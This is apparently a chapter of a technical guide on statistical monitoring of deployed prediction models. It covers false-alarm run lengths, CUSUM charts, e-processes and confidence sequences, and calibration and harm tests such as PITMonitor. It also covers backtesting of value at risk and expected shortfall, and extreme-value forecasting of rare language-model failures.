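Many monitoring methods will eventually raise a false alarm, but they control how often this happens. The average run length is the average number of checks or cases before an alarm when nothing has changed. For independent daily tests at the 5% level, it is 20 days.

Run lengths vary widely around their average. If an unchanged model has a 1 in 200 chance of an alarm at each check, the average run length is 200 checks, but the first false alarm comes within 138 checks about half the time and within 21 checks about a tenth of the time. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the limit is wrong.

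Detection delay is the time or number of cases between a real change and the alarm. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer, but a real change then needs longer to push the statistic over it. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, analyze this trade-off. When false alarms are very rare, the leading term in the delay of a good method is

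ln(A) / I

where A is the average run length and I is the average evidence that each case provides after the change. More exactly, I is the average logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under the new conditions than under the old ones.

Take the invented clinic from the previous section, which sees 20 patients a day and whose event rate falls from 10% to 5%. For this change,

I = 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.10) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.90) = 0.0167

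Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10) / 0.0167, or about 138 patients, to the delay. That is one more week of wrong forecasts, which many clinics would accept. Smaller changes lengthen the delay much more, because the evidence per case shrinks roughly with the square of the change. A fall to 7.5% instead of 5% would take about four times as long to detect.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, introduced in industrial quality control in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence for one kind of change chosen in advance. According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), if the team knows exactly how the data behave before and after the change, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

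Franck and colleagues apply it to calibration. The team first chooses the error it wants to catch, for example that the true odds of the event are twice what the model forecasts. Each new outcome then changes the score by

W = ln(probability of the outcome if the error is present / probability according to the forecast)

For a forecast of 0.2, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Doubling them gives 0.5, which is a probability of one third. If the event occurs, W is ln(0.333 / 0.2), so the score rises by 0.51. If it does not occur, W is ln(0.667 / 0.8), so the score falls by 0.18. The score can't fall below zero:

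S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

Suppose five patients in a row have a forecast of 0.2, and the first, fourth and fifth have the event. The score goes from 0 to 0.51, 0.33, 0.15, 0.66 and 1.17. If the forecasts are right, each patient lowers the score by 0.04 on average, so it stays near zero. If the odds have doubled, each patient raises it by 0.05 on average, and it climbs until it crosses the limit. Without the floor at zero, several good years would push the score far down, and it would have to climb back up before a new problem could trigger an alarm.

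The size of each step depends on the forecast. An event adds 0.67 if the patient's forecast was 0.02, but only 0.11 if it was 0.8. A surgeon who takes high-risk patients therefore doesn't set off the chart just because more of them die. An earlier version of the chart, from 2000, monitored surgical results this way. Franck and colleagues extended it to several cases at a time and to forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious, using the same two-parameter curve as in their calibration test.

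A program sets the limit by simulation. Alongside the real chart, it runs 5,000 copies on artificial labels drawn from the forecasts, as in the previous section. At each time point, it sets the limit at the score that a fixed share of the copies exceed, such as 0.5%, and carries forward only the copies below that limit. With a share of 0.5%, an unchanged model has about a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm at each time point, even if the mix of patients varies.

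With that setting, the chart ran for an average of about 205 to 234 time points before raising an alarm on calibrated forecasts, close to the intended 200. When the researchers doubled or halved the odds, or stretched or compressed them to the same degree, the average fell to between 14 and 43. The average of 14 time points came from a scenario with about four cases per time point, so the chart needed about 56 cases to raise an alarm. The simulation favored the chart, because each version was designed to detect the exact error that the researchers had introduced.

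In a test closer to real use, a neural network estimated the probability that a photograph showed a vehicle rather than an animal. Franck and colleagues left out all birds and planes when they trained and recalibrated it. The chart gave no alarm during the first 3,500 images, which also contained no birds or planes. From image 3,501, half of the images showed one or the other, and the alarm came at image 3,533. The limit was set so that the chance of a false alarm was only 1 in 100,000 per image. When the training data included birds and planes from the start, the chart gave no alarm in 7,500 images. The researchers point out that in practice new kinds of object would probably appear a few at a time, so detection would take longer.

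The same test showed the chart's main weakness, which is that it can miss errors it wasn't designed to detect. Of four charts, the two designed to detect events becoming more common than forecast or forecasts becoming too extreme caught the problem, while the two designed for the opposite errors missed it. A team that doesn't know what will go wrong has to run several charts at once, and each one adds false alarms.

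### Evidence that stays valid at every look

The ratios used in the CUSUM chart can also give a much stronger guarantee, that an unchanged model will probably never cause a false alarm. The method is easiest to explain as a bet.

If the true odds were double those implied by a forecast of 0.2, the event would be 1.67 times as likely as forecast and its absence 0.83 times as likely. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each case. Each event multiplies the money by 1.67 and each non-event by 0.83. If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.83, which is 1, so the game is fair. If events are more common than forecast, the game favors the gambler, so a large gain is evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

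The gambler's running wealth is an e-process, which means that while nothing has changed, the average wealth is at most $1 whatever rule the gambler uses to decide when to stop. Suppose 1,000 gamblers start with $1 each and stop if they reach $20. On average, at most 50 of them can reach it, because more than 50 would hold more than the $1,000 the group started with, and the group's average total can't grow while nothing has changed. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%. More generally, Ville's inequality (1939) states that the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A team can therefore check the score as often as it likes and keep the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most 5% by setting the limit at 20, or to at most 1% by setting it at 100.

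The team can bet on batches instead of single cases. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes how to score a batch, multiply the total by that score, and then decide whether to collect another batch. The team must fix the scoring rule for each batch before seeing it, and it can't drop a batch because the result was inconvenient. A single batch with a score of zero would permanently erase all earlier evidence. One remedy is to average each batch's score with 1, so that no batch can remove more than half of the accumulated evidence.

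Late labels also complicate repeated testing. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simple multiplication does not give a valid test when forecasts are made more than one period ahead, because the next forecasts come out before the outcomes of the previous ones.

The 5% is an upper bound on the false alarm rate, and the actual rate is often lower. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. A procedure that stays below the 5% limit detects real changes more slowly than necessary. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) works on sharper limits that recover some of this lost power and keep the guarantee.

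A more serious problem arises when a change comes late. If every forecast is 0.2 and the true probability is also 0.2, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 0.044 per case on average, so almost nothing is left after 1,000 cases. If the true odds of the event then double, the gambler needs about 900 cases to get back to $1 and another 60 or so to reach $20. The floor at zero in a CUSUM chart is equivalent to topping the gambler's wealth back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The chart therefore detects late changes quickly, but the added money makes the game unfair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

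Two methods avoid this, and both start a new gambler at every case. The first gives each new gambler a full dollar and sounds the alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches a limit A. Shin and colleagues call such a sum an e-detector and prove that its average run length is at least A. Their proof doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the data. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), this was the first method with a provable run length for many such problems.

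Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had played badly in 2010–11. They treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as "unchanged" and an average above +1 as an improvement, and they set the limit at 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. They assumed nothing about the scores except that no margin would exceed 80 points.

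The second way splits a single dollar among all the possible starting times, with less for later ones. The total is still one fair game, so the lifetime guarantee still holds. Saha and Ramdas show that the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, which is a small increase if the goal is already to make false alarms very rare.

With a limit of 20, the first method guarantees only an average of at least 20 checks before a false alarm, while the second guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever having one. Xu tested a sum of the first kind, with the same limit, on 144-month runs in which the model was exactly at the edge of its tolerance. It gave a false alarm in 49% to 58% of runs. A manager who hears that a monitor "works at the 5% level" should ask which guarantee is meant.

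A confidence sequence uses the same mathematics to produce a running interval for an unknown quantity, such as an error rate. With a probability of at least 95%, the interval contains the true value at every look. One way to build it is to run an e-process against every possible value and keep the values whose score has never reached 20. In Xu's simulations, confidence sequences contained the true slope at all 36 looks in at least 97.6% of runs, compared with 14% to 18% for the ordinary monthly intervals. If the team knew in advance that there would be 36 looks, Bonferroni intervals on the same accumulated data were about as narrow. After 240 looks with no fixed end, the confidence sequence was 27% to 34% narrower than intervals that divided the 5% chance of error over an endless series of looks. Confidence sequences are therefore most useful to teams that don't know how long they will be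 monitoring.

### Testing whether harm exceeds a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to detect the harmful shifts they had defined, in which a model's error exceeds its launch level by more than a tolerance. The team chooses a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss. If the team accepts a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, the test has three steps:

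1. From the launch sample, calculate an upper bound U on the launch risk that holds with a probability of 97.5%.
2. As labels arrive, update a lower bound L on the live risk, using a confidence sequence that holds at every look with a probability of 97.5%.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The two bounds can each fail 2.5% of the time, which adds up to the accepted 5%. The test works with any model because it uses only the losses.

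In one of their simulations, the launch sample had 1,000 cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk, and the tolerance was five points. If the measured error at launch was 10%, the alarm would sound when the lower bound on the live error passed 17.5%. A real rise of six points exceeds the tolerance but takes the error only to 16%, so the test may never detect it, however many live cases the team collects. Only a larger launch sample narrows the range of excessive rises that the test can miss.

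The losses must be bounded, meaning that there is a worst possible value. If a single loss can be arbitrarily large, a thousand harmless cases don't rule out a rare one that would dominate the average, so no valid bound on the average exists without further assumptions. Misclassification loss and the Brier score meet this requirement because both lie between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score can be infinite. Financial losses often have no upper limit, which is one reason banks' tests of expected shortfall use a different e-process.

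The test also needs a loss that can be computed for each case. Expected calibration error is defined only for groups of cases, so the test cannot use it directly. The Brier score can be computed for each case, but it can improve while calibration gets worse, so a team that uses it here could miss the kind of drift that affected EuroSCORE.

On real images, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise an alarm, but moving them sideways or up and down did, although a person would hardly notice the difference. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the heaviest of three levels consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

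When conditions keep changing, the test applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record dilutes a new problem. Suppose the error rate was 10% for 10,000 cases and then rises to 25%. The running average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound takes longer. The team can avoid this dilution by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. However, this no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm, is at least 1/α.

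### Testing whether calibration has changed

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which tests whether a model's calibration has changed since monitoring began, without needing a launch sample or a tolerance. It uses the probability integral transform from the previous section, u = F(y), which is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome or anything lower.

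PITMonitor first ranks each new u among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, the newest value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The program converts the rank r of case t into a number between 0 and 1,

p = (r − 1 + v) / t

where v is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps. If the 500th value ranks 490th, p is about 0.98. While calibration is stable, the values of p spread evenly.

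It then bets that the next p will fall where earlier ones have been most common. The range from 0 to 1 is split into 100 bins. The payout is 100 times the share of past values in the bin where the next p lands, so a bin with 3% of them pays 3 and a bin with 0.5% pays 0.5. Each bin starts with one artificial value so none pays zero. If the values of p are spread evenly, the average payout is 1 and the game is fair.

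Finally, it divides the initial dollar among all possible starting times, as in the second method above. A start at case t receives w_t = 1 / (t(t + 1)). The program doesn't have to keep a separate account for every start, because the total follows from the previous total M and the latest payout e:

M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + w_t)

The alarm sounds when M reaches 20, for at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm.

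Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from a standard software library, using 10,000 artificial data streams. In each, a neural network made numerical predictions for 2,500 cases under stable conditions and 2,500 after a drift began. The drift was sudden, gradual, or local (starting in one part of the input range and spreading in steps). The table compares PITMonitor with the strongest of the other detectors, ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window to the data. Delays are averaged over the runs in which the detector caught the drift.

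| Method | False alarms in 2,500 stable cases | Delay, sudden drift | Delay, gradual drift | Delay, local drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 189 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 27 cases | 115 cases |

PITMonitor kept false alarms below its 5% limit and detected the drift in every run without an earlier false alarm. But ADWIN was better on every measure, and it detected local drift almost 17 times as fast. PITMonitor gathered enough evidence of local drift only after the drift had spread widely.

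ADWIN has no guarantee against false alarms over the whole life of the model. It limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but the number of comparisons keeps growing with the stream. Its 0.9% chance of a false alarm applies to 2,500 cases from one artificial source. Extrapolating that rate to 250,000 cases gives about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The benchmark favors ADWIN for short deployments or where false alarms do little harm. A lifetime guarantee matters more when monitoring has no end date and every alarm triggers an expensive investigation.

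The other detectors ran with their default limits, and four of the seven gave false alarms in more than 90% of runs. The Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to a CUSUM chart, had the highest rate, at 99.6%. Its calculation was sound, but its default limit did not suit this stream.

PITMonitor raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it worsens, because either change alters the distribution of u. A team has to compare histograms of u from before and after the alarm to see which way calibration changed. PITMonitor also does not detect a constant error. If a model's forecasts are equally wrong from the first case to the last, each new u still has the same chance of any rank. This type of monitor would therefore be the wrong tool for a problem like the one in Dutch heart surgery, where EuroSCORE II's forecasts were too high from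 the start.

Third, the alarm responds more slowly after a long stable period. A start at case 1,000 receives only about a millionth of the initial dollar, so it has to grow about 20-million-fold to set off the alarm by itself. The bins also contain so many old values that the bets adapt slowly. New cases enter the ranking too, so as they accumulate, they stop looking unusual and the values of p spread evenly again. If the alarm hasn't sounded by then, it may never do so. Farran suggests using fewer bins or emptying them from time to time.

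The guarantee requires the values of u to be independent and have the same distribution before any change. A model whose errors vary with the seasons, like the pneumonia model in the veterans' hospitals, doesn't meet this requirement, and the false alarm rate could then exceed 5%.

### Three questions that need different monitors

The methods so far separately test whether the model is miscalibrated, whether its calibration has changed, and whether the harm exceeds the tolerance. Invented examples show how the results can differ. Here, harm means a rise of more than five percentage points in the share of wrong classifications since launch.

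| Invented situation | Miscalibrated now? | Calibration changed? | Harm beyond tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts slightly too high since launch | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasts too high at launch, correct now | No | Yes | No |
| Forecasts drift by one percentage point | Yes | Yes | No |
| A faulty data feed scrambles the forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New cases are much harder to classify, and forecasts reflect this | No | No | Yes |

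The calibration CUSUM chart addresses the first question because it compares outcomes with the forecasts. A model that was never calibrated therefore triggers an alarm almost at once. In the image test, the chart climbed immediately when given the network's raw scores, and monitoring made sense only after recalibration. The e-values for inflation forecasts address the same question, and the team does not have to specify when the problem began.

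PITMonitor addresses the second question. It suits a team that has adjusted its decisions to its model's known error, because any change would upset that adjustment. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test addresses the third, and it is the only one of these methods that can ignore a real but harmless change. However, it measures harm relative to launch, so a model that was bad from the start passes. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a team can use an absolute limit instead, such as raising an alarm when accuracy falls below 80%.

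Xu's mortgage study shows the difference on real loans. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance and pay off their old mortgages, so early repayments exceed the forecasts. The model may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to repay early, in which case the bank needs to adjust only the overall level of the forecasts. If it is wrong about that, the bank has to review the model. Xu distinguishes these cases by taking the number of repayments in each month as given and testing only which loans were repaid. The overall level then cancels out of the calculation, leaving evidence about the calibration slope.

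Xu ran several monitors on loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac from January 2016 to August 2025. One model was frozen as of 2015, and the other was retrained every January. A monitor of the overall level, which allowed the odds to be off by about 10%, raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. A monitor for changes in the slope raised an alarm for the frozen model in April 2018, indicating a weaker relation between forecasts and outcomes. A third monitor, which tested whether the slope had fallen below its tolerance, never raised an alarm for either model. These results can all be correct, because the level was wrong and the frozen model's slope had changed while staying within the range Xu had set in advance. But Xu made the third monitor the main test of the slope only after seeing results from these loans, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as proof that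 the method works.

The retrained model's slope also set off the change monitor in August 2019, but by rising. A bank that treated every alarm as a sign of decline would have misread this one.

Testing for a change in slope separately makes detection slower. In Xu's simulations, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, well below the tolerance. A monitor that responded only to the slope detected this in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM chart of the forecasts detected it in every run, with a median delay of 16 months. But the chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall level had changed and in 74% of runs where only the mix of loans had changed. A bank could reasonably treat a CUSUM alarm as a reason to investigate, but not as evidence that the model needs replacing.

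## Measuring the worst outcomes

Most of the monitors described so far track averages, such as the average error or the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. A tail metric measures the rare, worst outcomes. It matters when the harm from one bad case can outweigh the benefit of thousands of good ones, as with a bank's largest trading loss or a chatbot's instructions for making a poison.

### The main tail metrics

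Value at risk (VaR) is a high quantile of loss. The 99% VaR is the level that 99% of losses do not exceed. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. At level p, it is the average of all the VaR levels from p upward:

ES_p = 1 / (1 − p) × ∫ VaR_a da, for a from p to 1

Two invented records of 1,000 losses show how the metrics differ. Record A has 900 losses of $90, 90 of $180 and ten of $280. Record B has 900 losses of $50, 90 of $180, nine of $200 and one of $37,000.

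| Metric | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $100 | $100 |
| 99% VaR | $180 | $180 |
| Losses above $180 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% ES | $280 | $3,880 |

Neither the average nor VaR distinguishes the records. VaR shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. Only ES reflects the $37,000 loss. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with ES as the standard measure of market risk largely because ES captures the size of extreme losses.

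The exceedance rate is the share of cases in which the loss passes a threshold. If the threshold is a correct 99% value-at-risk forecast, the rate should be 1%. When the forecasts are right every day, each day has an independent 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever the distribution of the losses. Dimitriadis and Hoga (2026), in *Systemic Risk Surveillance*, use this fact to simulate alarm limits for a monitoring period of fixed length. Their monitor checks both the number of exceedances and whether they cluster. A correct 99% forecast should produce about ten exceedances spread over four years of trading, but ten in one month suggest that the forecast reacts too slowly to a crisis.

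Worst-group error is the error rate in the group of cases where the model performs worst. Small samples inflate the measured value, as they do for expected calibration error. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases in each of ten groups and a team checks 100 cases per group, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 8.6%, even though the true worst-group error is 5%.

The severe-failure rate is the share of cases that end in a failure the team defines as severe, such as a fatal drug dose or the deletion of a customer's data. The team needs to write the definition before looking at the cases. Otherwise, reviewers can alter the rate by changing their minds about which failures are severe.

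### Good calibration with a dangerous tail

A model can pass every calibration check in the earlier sections and still be badly wrong about the cases that matter most. In an invented example, a hospital model predicts the risk of fatal drug reactions for 100,000 patients. Its forecasts are right for all but 100 of them, who have a rare gene variant. The model gives each of the 100 a 0.1% risk, but the true risk is 10%. It therefore predicts 0.1 deaths in this group, when about ten will occur. Even if these patients had their own bin, they would add only about 0.0001 to the expected calibration error.

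A bank that checks only its 95% value at risk (VaR), the loss exceeded 5% of the time, can judge a model prudent when it underestimates the worst losses. Financial losses tend to have heavier tails than the normal distribution, and statisticians often model them with Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) consider a forecaster who assumes normal losses with the correct mean and variance when the losses follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The forecast 95% VaR is 2.85, which is higher than the true value of 2.35 and therefore cautious. But the forecast 99% expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is 4.62, about a third below the true value of 7.00.

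### How many cases a rare failure needs

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen cases and find no severe failure. If the true rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives

q ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a team checks n cases and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 1,000 clean cases rule out rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. If the team finds one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

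The 3/n bound on the failure rate depends on conditions that are easy to break. The cases must be a random sample of real use, and they must be independent, so 1,000 messages from one user do not count as 1,000 cases. Reviewers must also recognize every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. And a team can't restart the count after each failure and report the first clean run, because with enough attempts it will eventually get one even if the failure rate is high.

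Detecting an increase takes more cases than bounding a rate. Suppose the failure rate was 1 in 10,000 at launch, and the team wants to know whether it has doubled. In 90,000 randomly chosen cases, the team should expect nine failures at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the doubling. At one minute per case, this review takes 1,500 hours. A tenfold rise is much easier to detect. With 3,000 cases and an alarm at two or more failures, the chance of a false alarm is again about 4%, and the chance of detection is 80%. These figures are for a single test. A monitor that can raise an alarm each time the team checks the results needs more cases.

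Expected shortfall (ES) has the same problem, because most of the data only determine where the tail begins. The 99% ES of 1,000 losses is the average of the ten largest. In record B, one of those ten accounts for nearly all of the ES. If that loss had been $200 like the other nine, the ES would have been $200 instead of $3,880. So when a dashboard shows a quarterly 99% ES for a few hundred cases, the figure mostly reflects chance.

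### Why expected shortfall cannot be scored alone

A scoring rule lets a team compare two forecasters using their forecasts and the outcomes. Squared error works for forecasts of an average because its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true average. A similar rule exists for VaR but not for ES alone, so statisticians say that ES is not elicitable.

A small example shows why, using the worst half of losses instead of the worst 1%. On a calm day the loss is always $2, so the worst half averages $2. On a wild day the loss is $4 with probability 1/4 and $0 otherwise. The worst half is then split evenly between $4 and $0 losses, so it also averages $2. Now suppose a coin toss decides which kind of day it is, and the forecaster does not see the result. The loss is then $4 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 1/2 and $0 with probability 3/8. The worst half consists of all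 the $4 losses and three quarters of the $2 losses, and averages $2.50.

If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of $2 would have the best expected score on calm days and on wild days. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of those two scores, so $2 would be the best forecast there too. But the correct forecast under the coin toss is $2.50, so no rule can give the correct forecast the best expected score in all three situations.

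Adding VaR removes the contradiction. The level that half of the losses do not exceed is $2 on calm days and $0 on wild days, so the two kinds of day no longer share the same correct forecast. The following formula shows how the two measures fit together:

ES_p = the lowest value, over all z, of z + average of max(x − z, 0) / (1 − p)

Here x is the loss, and the lowest value occurs when z is the VaR. Once the VaR is known, ES is the VaR plus an ordinary average, which can be scored. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) discusses the consequences for banks' tests. A team comparing models on ES should also require a VaR forecast from each model and score its two forecasts together.

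### Testing expected shortfall every day

Scoring compares forecasters, but a regulator usually has only one bank's forecasts and wants to know whether they are too low. The regulator can check this by backtesting, which compares past forecasts with actual losses. Conventional backtests of ES mostly require a fixed amount of data, so false alarms accumulate when the tests are run daily, as described in the previous section. They can also go wrong when a model has many inputs. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (Du, Escanciano and Pei, 2026) shows in simulations that such tests can reject the best possible forecast far too often, because they count the error from fitting a large model as a fault in the forecast.

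Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, solve the problem of repeated checks with an e-process, the running score of evidence that stays valid at every look. Each day the bank reports a VaR forecast z and an ES forecast r. After the loss x is known, the test calculates

e = max(x − z, 0) / ((1 − p) × (r − z))

and updates the score M by

M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 − λ + λe)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score staked on that day. The rule for choosing λ may use past losses but not the current one.

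Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% VaR of $2.0 million and an ES of $2.5 million, and then loses $3.0 million. The loss exceeds the VaR by $1.0 million, so e = 1.0 / (0.025 × 0.5) = 80. With λ at 0.01, the multiplier is 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79, and a score of 1.20 rises to 2.15. If the loss is below $2.0 million, e is 0 and the score falls by 1%.

If both forecasts are right, losses exceed the VaR on 2.5% of days, or one day in 40. The average excess on those days is $0.5 million, which gives e = 40. Over all days, e averages 0.025 × 40 = 1, so the bet is fair. Over 40 days with one exceedance of average size, the score falls by about 6%. If the true ES is higher than the forecast, e averages more than 1, and a suitable λ makes the score grow.

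This test needs no upper limit on losses, unlike the test of average harm in the previous section, because a very large loss adds to the evidence against the bank's forecast. Wang and colleagues treat scores of 2, 5 and 10 as roughly minor, substantial and strong evidence. If the forecasts are adequate, the chance of ever reaching these scores is at most 50%, 20% and 10%, respectively.

The test's weak point is that a bank can trigger an alarm by overstating its VaR while leaving its ES unchanged, even though neither forecast is too low. This shrinks the gap r − z and so increases e. In the example, a VaR forecast of $2.4 million would have raised e from 80 to 240 for the same loss. Raising both forecasts by the same percentage or the same amount avoids this. A bank can also pass the test by deliberately overstating its ES, but it then has to hold more capital, which regulators generally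 do not mind.

In *ERCIM News*, Ruodu Wang, one of the method's authors, describes a trial on the NASDAQ stock index from 2005 to 2021. The method quickly rejected forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks. It took longer to reject those that allowed for heavy, lopsided tails, and the only forecast it never rejected was set 10% above the lopsided one. This could be an argument for a margin of safety, but one index over 17 years can't establish how large the margin should be.

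### What the 2026 extensions found

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated how many days the test needs to detect a bank that understates its risk. The table gives their results for an 80% chance of detection at the 99% level, when the bank understates VaR and ES by the same percentage. The heavy-tailed losses follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| Understatement | Days needed, normal losses | Days needed, heavy-tailed losses |
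|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 100 |
| 30% | 147 | 465 |
| 20% | 384 | 1,371 |
| 10% | 1,708 | More than 6,000 |

Six thousand trading days are about 24 years, so the test is practical for detecting a bank that reports half its risk but not one that reports 90% of it. The test is slow because its statistic is zero unless the loss exceeds the forecast VaR. At the 99.9% level, losses exceed a correct VaR forecast on only about six days in 6,000.

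These results use an alarm limit of 3.5, which Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend for a false alarm rate of about 5%. In their simulations with correct forecasts and normal losses, the score crossed 3.5 in 3.7% of runs of up to 1,000 days. But mathematically, that limit only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/3.5, or 29%, and more false alarms would occur over a longer period. A regulator who has to defend an alarm in court may prefer a limit of 20, which guarantees a rate of at most 5%. With normal losses and a 20% understatement, the higher limit raises the number of days needed from 384 to 653.

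A more extreme level can be faster to test. When a forecaster assumed normally distributed losses but the true losses followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, detecting the error took 1,218 days at the 99% level and 3,058 days at the 95% level. The error was mostly in the far tail, so the 95% figures were nearly right.

The other extension is for banks that report ES but not VaR. Putting a VaR estimated from past losses into the formula does not work, because any error in the estimate raises the average of e above 1, so the score can grow even when the ES forecast is correct. In *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, Wang and Yu (2026) instead keep a separate score for every plausible path of the VaR and report the lowest. One of these paths should be the true one, and the lowest score cannot be higher than the score for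 that path, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how losses behave. Wang and Yu use AR-GARCH, a common type of financial model in which the expected loss depends on the previous day's loss and volatile days tend to follow other volatile days. If no AR-GARCH path matches the true VaR, the guarantee fails.

Wang and Yu simulated such losses and made the ES forecasts too low by understating the tail of the daily shocks by 10%. They monitored each run for 500 days and counted how many reached a score of 5. With normal shocks, their method detected the problem in 42% of runs, compared with 44% for the original test, which received the true VaR. With heavy-tailed shocks, the figures were 12% and 7%. The shape of the tail therefore mattered much more than the lack of VaR forecasts. The new method's lead with heavy tails probably comes from its different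 rule for choosing λ, because it did even better when Wang and Yu supplied the true VaR and kept its bets the same.

On the NASDAQ data, the new method also raised alarms sooner. For the forecasts with heavy, lopsided tails, it reached a score of 10 after 541 trading days, while the original test with its recommended betting rule took 2,590. But the two methods started from different histories, so this difference isn't a reliable measure of which is better.

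### Extrapolating from common losses to rare ones

When the worst outcomes are too rare to count, a team can try to predict them from less extreme ones. Extreme value theory provides the justification. It shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. The share of these losses that exceed the threshold by more than y is

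(1 + sy / b)^(−1/s)

where b is the scale and s is the shape. When s is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y / b). A positive shape means a heavy tail, and a negative shape means that losses have an upper limit. A team can fit b and s to the worst 5% of its losses and then use the curve to calculate the 99.9% VaR or ES.

The result is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose a bank measures losses in millions above its 95% VaR, and the scale is 1. The table compares the ES for shapes of 0 and 0.2.

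| Level | ES if the shape is 0 | ES if the shape is 0.2 | Shortfall from assuming 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 99% | 2.61 | 3.62 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 4.91 | 8.67 | 43% |

The error grows as the bank extrapolates further. With 1,000 losses, only 50 lie in the worst 5%, so the standard error of the fitted shape is at least 0.14, which is too large to reliably distinguish a shape of 0 from one of 0.2. Backtesting is also slow to reveal the mistake. When Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a forecaster who made exactly this error, they needed 3,563 days of data, or about 14 years of trading, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 99% level.

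Extrapolation can also fail because it assumes that rare events come from the same process as common ones. If they don't, better fitting won't help. In record B, the nine losses of $200 are no basis for predicting a loss of $37,000, which might come from a typing error or a fraud unrelated to the usual losses. A threshold that is too low causes a similar problem, because the curve then describes ordinary losses instead of the tail. If conditions change after the data were collected, the curve describes a tail that no longer exists.

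### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Extrapolation is easier with language models because a team can give a model the same query thousands of times and measure how often the answer is harmful, whereas a loss happens only once. The team can then estimate each query's probability of failure, even if no ordinary test would show a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the failure probabilities of individual queries to predict the worst query a model will receive after launch. It applies extreme value theory to the score −ln(−ln q), where q is a query's probability of failure. If the scores have the expected type of tail, −ln q for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

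In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a failure probability q of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln q are 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in queries divides −ln q by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives forecasts of 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. The last value corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.7%, or about one failure in 60 attempts. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures, but the forecast is that one of the first 100,000 users will send a query that fails this often.

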